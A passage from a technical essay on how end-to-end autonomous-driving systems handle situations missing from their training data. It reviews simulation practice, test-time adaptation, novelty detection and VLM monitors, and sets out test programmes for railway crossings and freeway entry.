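A positive $A_i$ makes path $i$ more likely in future. If all 32 paths hit the pedestrian and earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. Only 26.3% of the groups gave any learning signal, and only 1.3% would have reinforced a safe path.

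One way around this is to begin with random behaviour and practise on a very large scale. *DriveZero* (Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the carmaker Xiaomi. A "teacher" planner practised for about 21 hours in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, each starting from a recorded nuPlan scene. It used true object data instead of camera images. A camera-based "student" then learned to plan the paths the teacher would have driven.

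The student's PDM score on NAVSIM was 94.8, the same as the recorded human drivers', and an extra 237,000 simulated scenes raised it to 95.3. A controlled comparison with a smaller network gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from:

| Paths the student learned from | PDM score |
|---|---|
| Human drivers' | 93.92 |
| The teacher's, for the recorded route | 93.61 |
| The teacher's, with alternative routes added | 94.41 |

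Replacing the human paths with the teacher's lowered the score slightly. The benefit came from having the teacher drive other routes through the same scene, which creates examples missing from the recordings. For instance, a recording of a car driving past an on-ramp could be used to create an example of turning onto it, if the map includes the ramp.

NAVSIM can't show whether this helps in unseen situations. Its recordings come from nuPlan, as do the teacher's practice scenes, and its test streets largely overlap with its training streets. HUGSIM is a better test because its scenes come from four other datasets, although the student's vision network was trained partly on driving images from one of them, Waymo's. Without any training in the simulator, the student scored 39.4 out of 100, and 46.6 with the extra simulated scenes. The previous best was 38.5. In the hardest group of scenes, however,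 the extra data lowered the score from 28.7 to 27.6. *DriveZero* reports no test that keeps a manoeuvre or a type of structure out of training.

The method also has a limit that more practice won't remove. The teacher's input consists of road users, a map and the state of traffic lights. It doesn't include railway gates, so unless the developers add them, the teacher can't learn to stop for one or teach the student to do so.

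### Practising on the map of a new city

Practice can start from a map instead of recordings. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a planner to imitate human driving in Boston. They then built a simulator of Singapore from its lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and let the planner practise there against copies of itself. They rewarded it for reaching a goal and penalised it for colliding, leaving the road or departing from the driving style it had learned in Boston.

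The unadapted Boston planner reached its goal in 42% of Singapore test scenes. After practice on the Singapore map, different versions of the planner succeeded in 87% to 94%. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of scenes to 0.9%, and those involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

In a control experiment, the researchers had the planner practise in Boston instead. It then did better in Singapore than the unadapted version but far worse than the version that had practised there, so practice helped mostly with the kind of road it took place on. This agrees with the results for CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning and lost fewer points in new cities than its rivals, but still lost 21 points.

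The training used Singapore's road layout but no recordings from Singapore drivers. The study shows that a map can replace recordings for learning a layout, but not that a planner can cope with a layout it has never practised on. The method also doesn't cover whatever the map leaves out. Wang and colleagues say kerbside parking and unmapped access areas were under-represented in simulated practice for this reason. A map that marks a railway crossing but not its gates would leave a similar gap.

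Freeway ramps are on most maps, so this looks like a promising way to practise merging before a company has recorded any merges. But every car in the simulator drives by the same policy during practice, so practice may never include a driver who refuses to make room. The planner also receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, so it could become excellent at choosing gaps and still depend on cameras that can't detect a car 160 metres back.

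### Adapting during the drive

Some researchers keep updating the model after deployment. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts a tiny share of a network's parameters after each camera frame, without labels. In SparseDrive, it changes 7,680 of 86 million parameters.

Two signals guide the changes. The first pushes the network's detections towards certainty by minimising

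$$-q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the confidence of a detection. This quantity is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The second compares where the model had planned for the car to be by now with where the car is. The method keeps a change only if it reduces this second error.

Most of the study's tests add noise, fog or snow to the images, but one concerns new places. The researchers trained SparseDrive on the Boston part of nuScenes alone and tested it in three districts of Singapore. They report how much of the difference from Boston the adaptation removes:

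$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{Boston}}}.$$

| District | Path error before | After | Recovery | Collisions before | After | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, for reference | 0.61 m | – | – | 0.01% | – | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 9.9% | 0.51% | 0.47% | 8.0% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 35.6% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 45.5% |
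| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21.3% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 44.4% |

Adaptation helped in all three districts, but most of the extra path error remained. The recovery figures are hard to interpret because Singapore's streets may simply be more difficult than Boston's. A model trained in Singapore would be a better reference than the Boston score, since both models could drive the same scenes.

A more serious problem is that the second signal depends on a human driver. In this open-loop test, the model compared its plan with what a competent driver had just done. In a driverless car, it would compare its plan with its own driving. If it fails to detect a railway crossing, plans to drive across and does so, the error is close to zero and the method does not correct the mistake.

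Fang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests on ten Bench2Drive routes with heavy image noise, and the driving scores of all five models improved. But where they tried several settings, they reported the one with the best score. Image noise also isn't a new kind of situation.

The confidence signal also can't supply a missing class. A model without a class for railway gates may give a gate a 30% chance of being a barrier, and pushing that figure towards 0% or 100% still leaves the model without a class for gates. The researchers note that confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

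Adapting with images from the new city before deployment is an alternative. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, store a set of learned scene codes, each paired with a path from human driving, and use them to produce training targets for the new city. The method first assigns a scene to a group of similar paths, such as left turns, and then predicts

$$\hat p = \bar w + k(e, B)\,K^{-1}\,\tilde W.$$

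Here $\bar w$ is the group's average path, $\tilde W$ contains the differences between the stored paths and that average, $K$ contains the similarities among the stored codes, and $k(e,B)$ measures how similar the new scene's code $e$ is to the stored codes $B$. When $e is unlike all the stored codes, $k(e,B)$ is close to zero and the prediction is close to $\bar w$. If the stored paths include no freeway entry, the target for a freeway entry may be little more than the average path for some other manoeuvre.

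### Which tests kept the situation unseen

| Remedy | Test | What stayed out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Edited hazards (ReactTrain) | Animals in the car's path | The object type, but not the response |
| Pretraining on images and text | Rare driving in KITScenes LongTail | Unknown |
| Practice from recorded scenes (DriveZero) | HUGSIM | The simulator, but not all of its source datasets and no chosen kind of situation |
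| Practice on a city's map | Singapore | Human driving there, but not the road layout |
| Adaptation during the drive | Three Singapore districts | All Singapore recordings, until the test drive |

By this standard, only ReactTrain has been shown to work on a kind of object its developers deliberately left out, and the model had already learned how to respond from the other objects. The two Singapore studies provide the next strongest evidence. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so the Boston models faced a different traffic rule as well as new streets. But one remedy included practice on the Singapore map, and the other recovered less than half of the difference. The DriveZero results show better driving in new scenes and the KITScenes results in rare ones, but neither study establishes that the kind of situation was new to the model.

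None of the five removed a manoeuvre such as freeway entry, or a structure such as a railway crossing, from the training data and then tested whether the remedy made up for the loss. For merging, practice on a map is the most promising remedy for planning, but it doesn't improve the detection of distant traffic. For the open crossing, pretraining may already let the car recognise what it sees. ReCogDrive's results with animals suggest that a modest number of examples could then connect that recognition to braking, provided they teach the car to stop before the rails.

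## Detecting unfamiliar scenes by novelty scores and model disagreement

No remedy described so far closes every coverage gap, so cars will keep encountering scenes missing from their training data. A system can flag such a scene when its novelty score passes a threshold, either while the car is driving or later, when developers search recorded drives for gaps. Searching recordings is easier because a person can check each flag, and a false one only wastes time.

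### Four ways to score novelty

The simplest score uses the class probabilities $p_k$ that a network already computes:

$$s_{\text{prob}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k.$$

It is high when no class stands out. But as the softmax example showed, a network can assign a very high probability to one class even when the object is outside its class list. Some detectors therefore use the highest raw score instead, which would have differed between the two sets of scores in that example.

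Another approach compares the network's internal features. Schmidt and colleagues average the features of each image into one vector $z$ and store the vectors of all training images. The score of a new image is its distance from the 50th-nearest stored vector:

$$s_{\text{dist}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(50)} \rVert^2.$$

Another method fits a smooth density to the stored vectors and treats low density as novelty. Because the features are averaged over the grid, a small object hardly changes the result. If the grid has 8,000 cells and a railway gate fills 40 of them, the gate contributes 0.5% of the average.

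Reconstruction error needs a second model, one that has learned to generate images of normal driving. If $\hat x$ is the image it generates for a scene $x$, the score is

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2.$$

The hope is that the model reproduces familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly.

Finally, two separately trained models $f$ and $g$ can label the same $N$ points or pixels, and the score is the share on which they differ:

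$$s_{\text{dis}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq g(x_i)\big].$$

Model disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar scene only when the models make different mistakes. Two models trained on data with the same gap may give the same wrong answer.

### False alarms when the event is rare

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also flags more familiar ones. To compare detectors, researchers fix the detection rate, usually at 95%, and report the share of familiar scenes that the detector flags at that setting. This is the *false alarm rate at 95% detection*, or FPR95.

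Even a low rate produces many false alarms if the event is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of scenes that are unfamiliar, $R$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. Then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{F\,(1-\pi)}{R\,\pi}.$$

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes but also 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 scenes it raises about 500 false alarms and an average of 0.95 true ones, a ratio of 526 to one. If each scene lasts 20 seconds, a car would get nine false alarms an hour and a true one about every 58 hours. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to roughly 0.01% for false and true alarms to be equally common.

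The same detector could still be very useful for searching recordings. A reviewer would need 56 hours to watch all 10,000 scenes but under three to watch the 500 flagged ones, which have a 95% chance of including the scene being sought.

### Results with fog, lost cargo and traffic cones

Schmidt and colleagues, who define a corner case by its absence from the training distribution, built a detector with two parts. One looks for unknown objects pixel by pixel, and the other scores the whole image to detect changes such as bad weather. They trained on Cityscapes and tested the whole-image part on other data:

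| Test images | FPR95, distance score | FPR95, density score |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| A2D2 (another driving dataset) | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 62.0% | 64.1% |

ACDC, A2D2 and the Indian dataset also came from different cameras, so the low false alarm rates may partly reflect the score detecting the camera. Foggy Cityscapes is a fairer test because it adds artificial fog to Cityscapes images, which keeps the camera the same. There, the detector flagged more than 60% of the ordinary images. Averaging the network's pixel-by-pixel uncertainty did even worse, with false alarm rates of 90% to 100% across the five datasets.

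The fog result is less bad than it looks, since much of the fog was too thin to do much harm, and the detector mostly missed that thin fog. Across three levels of fog, from thin to thick, the density score's false alarm rate fell from 84% to 45% to 7%, while the accuracy of one of the two segmentation networks fell from 75.8 to 73.6 to 68.5 out of 100.

The test for unknown objects used Lost and Found, a set of images with small obstacles on the road, and a second version with added fog. The better of the two networks, Prior2Former, had a false alarm rate of 16.8% among ordinary pixels in clear air and 17.6% in the thickest fog. For the other, U3HS, the rate rose from 26.1% to 40.8%. The whole-image score did much worse here than on Cityscapes, with a false alarm rate of 48% in the thickest fog. Pixel rates understate the problem for a driver, because a detector that flags 17% of ordinary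 pixels will flag some in almost every image. The system therefore needs another rule for which patches to ignore.

In *SDAC*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in the CARLA simulator, so they knew exactly what the training images lacked. The normal images contain cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles in clear weather. One test set adds trucks and buses, and another adds props such as boxes and traffic cones.

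Existing detectors did poorly. ORE, which is designed to detect unknown objects, had an average precision of at most 0.04 out of 100 on both the trucks and buses and the props. OpenDet reached 55.5 on trucks and buses but only 5.3 on props, and it assigned a familiar class to 252 of the 377 trucks and buses. SML, which takes the highest raw score and adjusts it for each class, had false alarm rates of 76% on trucks and buses and 73% on props.

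PEBAL did much better, at 18% and 23%, but its training included outside photographs as examples of unfamiliar objects. By Schmidt and colleagues' definition, whatever those photographs cover is no longer a corner case. The detectors are several years old, and newer ones may do better on the same images. Still, crews close freeway ramps with traffic cones, and a car whose training data lacked cones couldn't have relied on OpenDet to detect them.

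Reconstruction methods have had similar results. In the Karlsruhe dissertation *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) trained a generative model on simulated camera and lidar data without unusual objects. Comparing generated and actual images pixel by pixel gave a false alarm rate of 78%. Comparing them by learned visual features cut the rate to about 33%, and averaging the score over each object, using the simulator's perfect outlines, cut it to 17%. When Bogdoll kept only the highest-scoring object in each image, it was often the wrong one.

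### Two models trained in different ways

Bogdoll also tested disagreement on real lidar recordings, in an experiment that first appeared in *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (Bogdoll, Sartoris and colleagues, 2024). Two systems classify each lidar point as moving or static. One learned from human labels, while the other learned without labels to predict how points move from one scan to the next. The second system then groups the points into objects and checks their speed.

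The two systems disagreed on 4.6% of the points in ordinary recordings from around Karlsruhe. Human reviewers went through 20,350 frames and found that the label-trained system had marked a moving cyclist and walking pedestrians as static, and a parked car as moving. It repeatedly had trouble at red lights and with cars parked directly ahead.

According to the dissertation's abstract, the method found failures most often in seemingly normal situations. That's plausible, but the evaluation describes typical examples without counting them. The frames also came from ordinary driving, where most failures found will be in ordinary scenes. The result does show that searching only for strange-looking objects would miss real errors.

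On recordings chosen for their unusual objects, disagreement rose to 26% to 30% of points, but it did not locate those objects well. Only 13% of the disputed points belonged to a labelled unusual object, and the systems disagreed on 26% of the points that did. In a few scenes both systems made the same mistake, such as marking two walking pedestrians as static, so nothing was flagged. Bogdoll and colleagues call this limit unavoidable and suggest adding other triggers.

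The idea also works on whole driving plans. Bogdoll describes a later test-track study that compared a modular system's planned path and speed with those of an end-to-end model and found faults in both systems.

### Why an open crossing or a merge may score as normal

There seems to be no published test of these scores on railway crossings with raised gates, or on freeway entry after training without it. The following table therefore gives expectations:

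| Score | Open railway crossing | Freeway entry |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | Low novelty if the network confidently labels the rails as road | Low, since the cars are familiar |
| Distance or density of features | Low, since rails and gates fill little of the image | High for the freeway as a whole, but much the same on safe and dangerous ramps |
| Reconstruction error | Low if the model draws rails as it draws tram tracks or lane markings | Low for nearby cars, and tiny for a distant one |
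| Disagreement | Low if both models lack open crossings | Possibly high, if the car behind is within range of both models |

The definition of a corner case as a scene with $P_D(x, y) \approx 0$ explains the problem, because that probability has two factors:

$$P_D(x, y) = P_D(x)\,P_D(y \mid x).$$

An open crossing can look so much like plain road that $P_D(x)$ is fairly high, but such images are almost never labeled "crossing", so $P_D(y \mid x)$ for that label is close to zero. The correct label isn't available while the car is driving. Scores based on distance, density or reconstruction can measure only how common the input looks, so they miss a gap in $P_D(y \mid x)$.

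*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested failure monitors that read the internal features of VAD, an end-to-end planner, and LaneSegNet, a mapping model. It reports that simple predictors using only the car's own state and the model's outputs did better than these monitors. Adding the internal features to those predictors brought no clear gain.

Scoring movement instead of images may help with merges. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses a model that predicts the paths of road users and tests it on movement that has already happened. The score comes from the gradient of the prediction error, which measures how the network's last layer would have to change to reduce that error. This score ranked an unfamiliar case above a familiar one 70.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the error itself, which is close to chance. The method also separated normal merges from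 collisions with high accuracy in a simple highway simulator, but the two had very distinct driving patterns. The driving policy had also been trained on merging, so the test doesn't cover an unseen manoeuvre.

The Karlsruhe pair of models would be of little use on a ramp. The model trained without labels covers only points within 25 metres and in the front camera's view, so it can't detect a car coming up from behind. On highways, it also often classified fast oncoming vehicles as static.

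For the railway crossing, the most useful disagreement may be between perception and the map. If the map marks a crossing where perception outputs plain road, one of them is wrong. Developers could run this check on every recorded drive without a novelty score, but it only works for crossings on the map.

### Asking a vision-language model about the whole situation

Vision-language models can assess how the objects in a scene relate to each other. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for familiar objects in combinations that don't fit the context, such as traffic lights carried on a lorry. Its method, SAVANT, prompts a model to describe the street, infrastructure, movable objects and environment separately, then to assess the image together with the four descriptions. This raised the share of anomalies found by about 18.5 percentage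 points over plain prompting.

Brusnicki and colleagues then used SAVANT to label images and trained a small open model on them. The trained model detected 90.8% of the anomalies, with an overall accuracy of 93.8%. If both figures come from their balanced test set of 1,020 images, the false alarm rate is about 3.2%. The researchers left out temporal changes because the models had handled these poorly in earlier experiments. A single image also can't show whether a gate is rising or falling.

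An untrained model can do much worse. In *SENSE-VAD* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B flagged 67.6% of anomalous frames and 76.2% of normal ones, averaged over several questions. When asked about safety, it answered "dangerous" for every frame. It mentioned the relevant road users about equally often in both kinds of frame, so it detected them without identifying what made the scene abnormal.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, describe a monitor that assesses the car's actions as well as the scene. It uses a model to determine from the start of a clip whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, and compares the result with the car's actual motion. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor detected 77.3% of the wrong actions, against 53.6% for a model simply given the whole video, but its false alarm rate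 was higher, at 12.0% against 7.2%.

Applying the earlier one-in-10,000 rate to all three gives:

| Work | Anomalies flagged | Normal cases flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues | 90.8% | about 3.2% | about 350 |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 77.3% | 12.0% | about 1,550 |
| *SENSE-VAD* | 67.6% | 76.2% | about 11,300 |

The table shows that none of the models is close to usable as an alarm in a moving car. It isn't a ranking of the models, because the tests use different images and different definitions of an anomaly.

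*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) asks GPT-4o, among other questions about each object, "Is this common to see while driving?" The right answer is yes for a railway crossing or a freeway ramp, even when a particular system's training data contain neither. GPT-4o learned from the web and has no information about what that system's data lack. It should do better with cones across a ramp, because the arrangement itself is unusual.

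Comparing actions avoids this difficulty in principle, because an ordinary scene can still call for a particular action. But Adejumo and colleagues' categories are too coarse for the queue beyond the rails. A car that stops before the tracks and a car that stops on them both count as "stopped", so both match an expected stop. In a variant of the test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Failing to react is the more dangerous error at a crossing. That variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip. A car at 50 km/h travels 650 metres in that time, but the delay hardly matters when searching recordings.

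### Using a flag when stopping is dangerous

Bogdoll mentions that a car can respond to an anomaly on the road by keeping a larger distance from the unknown object, or by stopping and calling for remote help. The car may be unable to do either at the end of a merging lane or on railway tracks.

Slowing down on a ramp means the car has to detect traffic from farther away. In the earlier example, a car entering at 20 m/s had to detect traffic 85 metres back. If a flag makes it slow to 15 m/s, the distance increases to 116 metres, and if it stops at the end of the lane, the distance is 285 metres. With nine false alarms an hour, braking at every flag could make ordinary merges more dangerous than having no detector. A flag is most useful before the ramp, where the car can still take another route or ask a person to check. In a Level 2 car the driver could take over, but drivers who have had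 hundreds of false alarms may well ignore a real one.

The timing is even tighter at a railway crossing. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop gently, or 46 if the novelty flag takes a second to appear. If the flag appears later than that, stopping may leave the car on the rails, so it should drive clear if there is room beyond. The system therefore needs a rule that no novelty flag may stop the car on a crossing. Perception may have missed the rails, so the system should get their position from the map.

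More specific checks may be better for immediate decisions. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted movement of other road users and hand control to a fallback controller if the two conflict. In a merge, such a check could keep the car from pulling out in front of a lorry. But if perception hasn't detected the lorry, the monitor can't detect the conflict unless it has its own sensors.

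A flag that comes too late to help the car can still mark the recording. Developers can then find out what the system got wrong and add the scene to their tests.

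## How to build a test programme for coverage gaps

Developers can test for an unfamiliar scene before a car flags it. Road rules already describe situations such as railway crossings and freeway ramps, so a team can write tests for them before any of its cars has driven there. The team can then check which of these situations appear in the training data and put most of its effort into the ones that are missing.

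### List what the roads contain

The list of structures to test has to come from documents about roads, because a list made from recordings can't include a structure that nobody recorded. Traffic law, sign manuals and design manuals describe most of what road authorities build or put up. The US manual on traffic control devices, for instance, has one part on roadworks and other temporary closures and another on railway crossings.

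The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, outlines a way to find test scenarios. Developers divide the operational design domain into physical structures, environmental conditions, moving road users and operating limits. They then work out what each object can do and how the car should respond. They may look for scenarios in recorded data or have experts identify hazards systematically, but only the experts can add scenarios missing from the recordings. For critical scenarios, the Commission says test values shouldn't be limited to those "already observed in documented data bases".

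The regulation's example tables show how a team can list an object but omit the response to it. The table of objects includes railway signs and the signals at railway crossings. The table of responses covers braking cars, pedestrians and cyclists but has no entry for a railway signal. Both tables are only illustrations, and each manufacturer has to work out its own. A team can prevent such omissions by writing down the correct response to each item when adding it to the list.

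A test programme also needs a list of manoeuvres. AVSC, an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, recommends listing elemental driving behaviours and deriving measurements from them. For a merge, one measurement could be how hard the car behind has to brake.

An operator can shorten both lists by shrinking the domain. For example, it can drop railway crossings if its routing software keeps the cars away from them, even during detours.

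### Count separate encounters

The next step is to count how often each item occurs in the training data. For railway crossings, developers can match the recorded positions of their cars against a map of crossings, extract the recording of each pass and label the state of the gates.

Testers should count passes and places rather than frames. Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,200 passes at 40 crossings, with the gates raised in 1,100, lowered in 90, moving in ten and broken in none. Using the earlier figures of five seconds per pass with the gates raised and a minute with them lowered, the fleet has 5,500 seconds of raised gates and 5,400 of lowered ones. The frame counts are nearly equal, although the cars met raised gates about twelve times as often. By either count, the fleet has little or no data on moving and broken gates.

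No published number of examples is enough for every structure. Developers can find out whether they have enough by training the model on 10, 20 and then 40 crossings and testing each version on crossings left out of training. If the score is still rising at 40, the data contain too few crossings. A team that builds on a pretrained model often can't count the examples in that model's training data, so it should test every important item as if there were too few. The Good–Turing estimate can roughly predict how often cars will meet a type that is missing from the data.

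### Build tests for the thin entries

Each entry with little training data needs a hold-out test and a paired test. For the hold-out test, the team keeps every recording from certain crossings or ramps out of the training data, so that the model can't rely on having memorised the place.

The people who train the model shouldn't have access to the test scenes. A company could adopt Fail2Drive's ban on training with the test scenarios. Fail2Drive still allows pretraining on outside images, because tracing everything in them would be impractical.

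Everything the list doesn't mention, such as the trees, the road surface and the colour of the car ahead, should vary from one paired test to the next. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody can specify a road scene down to its pixels. They recommend recording under varied real conditions, which supply random details that a test track or simulator lacks. A sensible programme therefore uses real crossings for the ordinary states, with a safety driver at the wheel, and a simulator or closed track for an approaching train at a broken gate.

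### A railway crossing in fifteen tests

Five features describe a crossing well enough to begin with:

| Feature | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Absent, raised, moving, lowered, broken | 5 |
| Lights | Absent, dark, flashing | 3 |
| Train | None, approaching, present | 3 |
| Space beyond the rails | Clear, blocked | 2 |
| Conditions | Day, night, rain | 3 |

They make 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 270 combinations. A simulator could run them all at one crossing, but it could hardly do so at hundreds of sites after every software update, and a track team couldn't run them all. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French study of this problem, gives a criterion for choosing a smaller set: testing every possible scenario shouldn't give a significantly worse result than testing only the selected ones.

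Software testers often settle for covering pairs, which means that any two values of different features occur together in at least one test. The five gate states and three light states make 15 pairs, and each test contains only one of those, so the smallest possible set has 15 tests. This set reaches the minimum:

| Test | Gates | Lights | Train | Space beyond | Conditions | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
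| 1 | Absent | Absent | None | Clear | Night | Cross |
| 2 | Absent | Dark | Approaching | Blocked | Rain | Stop |
| 3 | Absent | Flashing | Present | Clear | Day | Stop |
| 4 | Raised | Absent | Present | Clear | Rain | Stop |
| 5 | Raised | Dark | None | Clear | Day | Cross |
| 6 | Raised | Flashing | Approaching | Blocked | Night | Stop |
| 7 | Moving | Absent | Approaching | Clear | Day | Stop |
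| 8 | Moving | Dark | Present | Clear | Night | Stop |
| 9 | Moving | Flashing | None | Blocked | Rain | Stop |
| 10 | Lowered | Absent | Present | Blocked | Night | Stop |
| 11 | Lowered | Dark | None | Clear | Rain | Stop |
| 12 | Lowered | Flashing | Approaching | Clear | Day | Stop |
| 13 | Broken | Absent | None | Blocked | Day | Stop and get help |
| 14 | Broken | Dark | Approaching | Clear | Night | Stop |
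| 15 | Broken | Flashing | Present | Clear | Rain | Stop |

The last column is based on the assumption that the car must stop whenever the lights flash, a gate isn't fully raised or a train is near. Local law may differ in the details.

The set never includes the dangerous case described earlier, with raised gates, dark lights, no train and a queue beyond the rails, although it covers every pair of those values. The space beyond the rails is blocked in five tests, but in each one a train, the lights or the gates already require the car to stop. A car that can't perceive a queue at all would therefore pass all 15. Covering every pair can miss failures that require three or more values at once, and one reason to stop can hide whether the car noticed another.

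Covering every group of three values would take at least 45 tests. Fewer tests are needed to target the combinations where the car's correct action depends on the queue. In these, the gates are absent or raised, the lights are absent or dark, and there is no train. Across the three conditions, that makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Testing each with the space clear and then blocked gives 12 pairs, or 24 tests. Two of these are already in the table (tests 1 and 5), so the whole programme comes to 37 tests.

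The extra tests also correct a bias in the scoring. Driving across is right in only 12 of the 270 combinations, so a car that stops at every crossing would handle 95.6% of them correctly, even though it would be useless and might endanger the traffic behind it. Testers should therefore report results separately for the runs where the car should cross.

Removing impossible combinations can increase the number of tests needed. Where the law requires lights at every gated crossing, 72 of the 270 combinations are ruled out. "Lights absent" can then occur only at crossings without gates, and it must still be tested with all three train states. That takes three tests. Gateless crossings need two more, one with dark lights and one with flashing lights. The other four gate states need three tests each, so the minimum rises from 15 to 17.

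The table also leaves out time. If the lights start flashing when a car at 50 km/h is 60 metres from the line, it can stop gently. At 20 metres it would have to brake at 4.8 m/s², and at 5 metres it can't stop before the line at all. All three cases appear in the table as "flashing". Testers should start the lights and gates at several distances, including the shortest one at which the car can still stop.

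### Freeway entry, with closures tested separately

A single table for freeway entry would have the same kind of hole. If the ramp is closed, the car should never reach the merge, so those tests would reveal nothing about how it handles traffic. Two smaller tables work better:

| Test set | Feature | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramp | What closes it | Cones across it, a sign only, a patrol car |
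| Closed ramp | Operator's map | Closure entered, closure missing |
| Closed ramp | Conditions | Day, night, rain |
| Open ramp | Nearest car behind | None, keeps its speed, makes room, speeds up |
| Open ramp | Speed at the end of the ramp | 36 km/h, 72 km/h |
| Open ramp | Merging lane | Full length, cut short by roadworks |
| Open ramp | Conditions | Day, night, rain |

The closed ramp has 18 combinations and needs at least 9 tests to cover every pair of factor values. The open ramp has 48 and needs at least 12. A run tests whether the car recognises the closure only if the closure is missing from the map. Each such run needs a matching run with the ramp open and the same cones, sign or patrol car beside it. Otherwise, a car that refuses every ramp with a cone nearby would pass.

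The car behind should start near the detection distances worked out earlier, which are 85 metres for an entry at 72 km/h and 160 metres for an entry at 36 km/h. A detector with too short a range will then fail the test.

Testers could base a pass mark on an EU rule about joining traffic at junctions. The European Commission says that traffic with priority shouldn't have to slow down. It also sets a minimum gap by assuming that the other driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at no more than 3 m/s². If a car joins at 72 km/h in front of one doing 108 km/h, the gap closes by 15 metres during the reaction and by almost 17 during the braking. On those assumptions, a gap of less than about 32 metres would be a failure even without a collision.

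### Score perception and planning separately

ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, describes a chain of causes useful for scoring. In the version that Abrecht and colleagues use, a triggering condition, such as a raised gate, exposes a weakness in the network. The network then gives a wrong output, which may or may not make the car behave dangerously, so testers should record both the output and the behaviour.

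| | Car acts correctly | Car acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Perception correct and in time | Pass | Planning failure |
| Perception wrong or late | Lucky pass, which counts as a perception failure | Perception failure, perhaps with a planning failure as well |

The test needs to define "in time" as a distance. At 50 km/h, perception should report the crossing and the state of its gates from at least 46 metres away, the distance calculated earlier for a gentle stop, and keep reporting them until the car is across. A report that first comes at 20 metres is late, even if it is correct.

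At an open crossing, a car whose perception fails will usually still pass the test by luck. A benchmark that scores only the driving, such as Fail2Drive, would count those runs as successes.

When perception and behaviour are both wrong, testers can rerun the scene with true object data, as suggested for hold-out tests. If the car still stops on the rails, the planner needs repair too. For an end-to-end model with no readable outputs, testers can only compare paired runs, such as the earlier pair with and without the crossing.

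### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails in a share $p$ of trials, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Independent trials, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
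| 37 | 7.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A car that completes 300 trials without a failure could still fail at one crossing in a hundred. A single failure in the 300 raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the mix of situations that the trials were drawn from. The 15 crossing tests are a deliberate search for faults and contain far more broken gates than any real road, so their failure rate isn't the failure rate on the road. To estimate the rate on the road, a team has to draw crossings and times of day at random from the operational design domain.

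Repeated runs at one site aren't independent. If a car recognises one crossing on a clear morning, it will probably recognise it again an hour later. Poh and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes when they calculated their intervals. A common approximation for $m$ runs at each site is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ runs from 0, for unrelated results, to 1, for identical ones. Take 300 clean runs made up of 30 at each of 10 crossings. With $\rho = 0.5$, they are worth about 19 independent trials, and the bound is 14%. With $\rho = 1$, they are worth 10, and the bound is 26%. If nothing failed, the results give no way to estimate $\rho$, so the cautious choice is to count crossings instead of runs.

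Some operators can avoid part of this problem. A robotaxi company with 40 crossings in its service area can test all of them. After that, no crossing is new to it until the area grows or somebody rebuilds one.

Paired tests need a different calculation. Suppose a team runs 40 crossings with a queue beyond the rails, once with the gates lowered and once with them raised, and counts a run as passed if perception reports the crossing in time:

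| | Passed with gates raised | Failed with gates raised |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with gates lowered | 21 | 9 |
| Failed with gates lowered | 1 | 9 |

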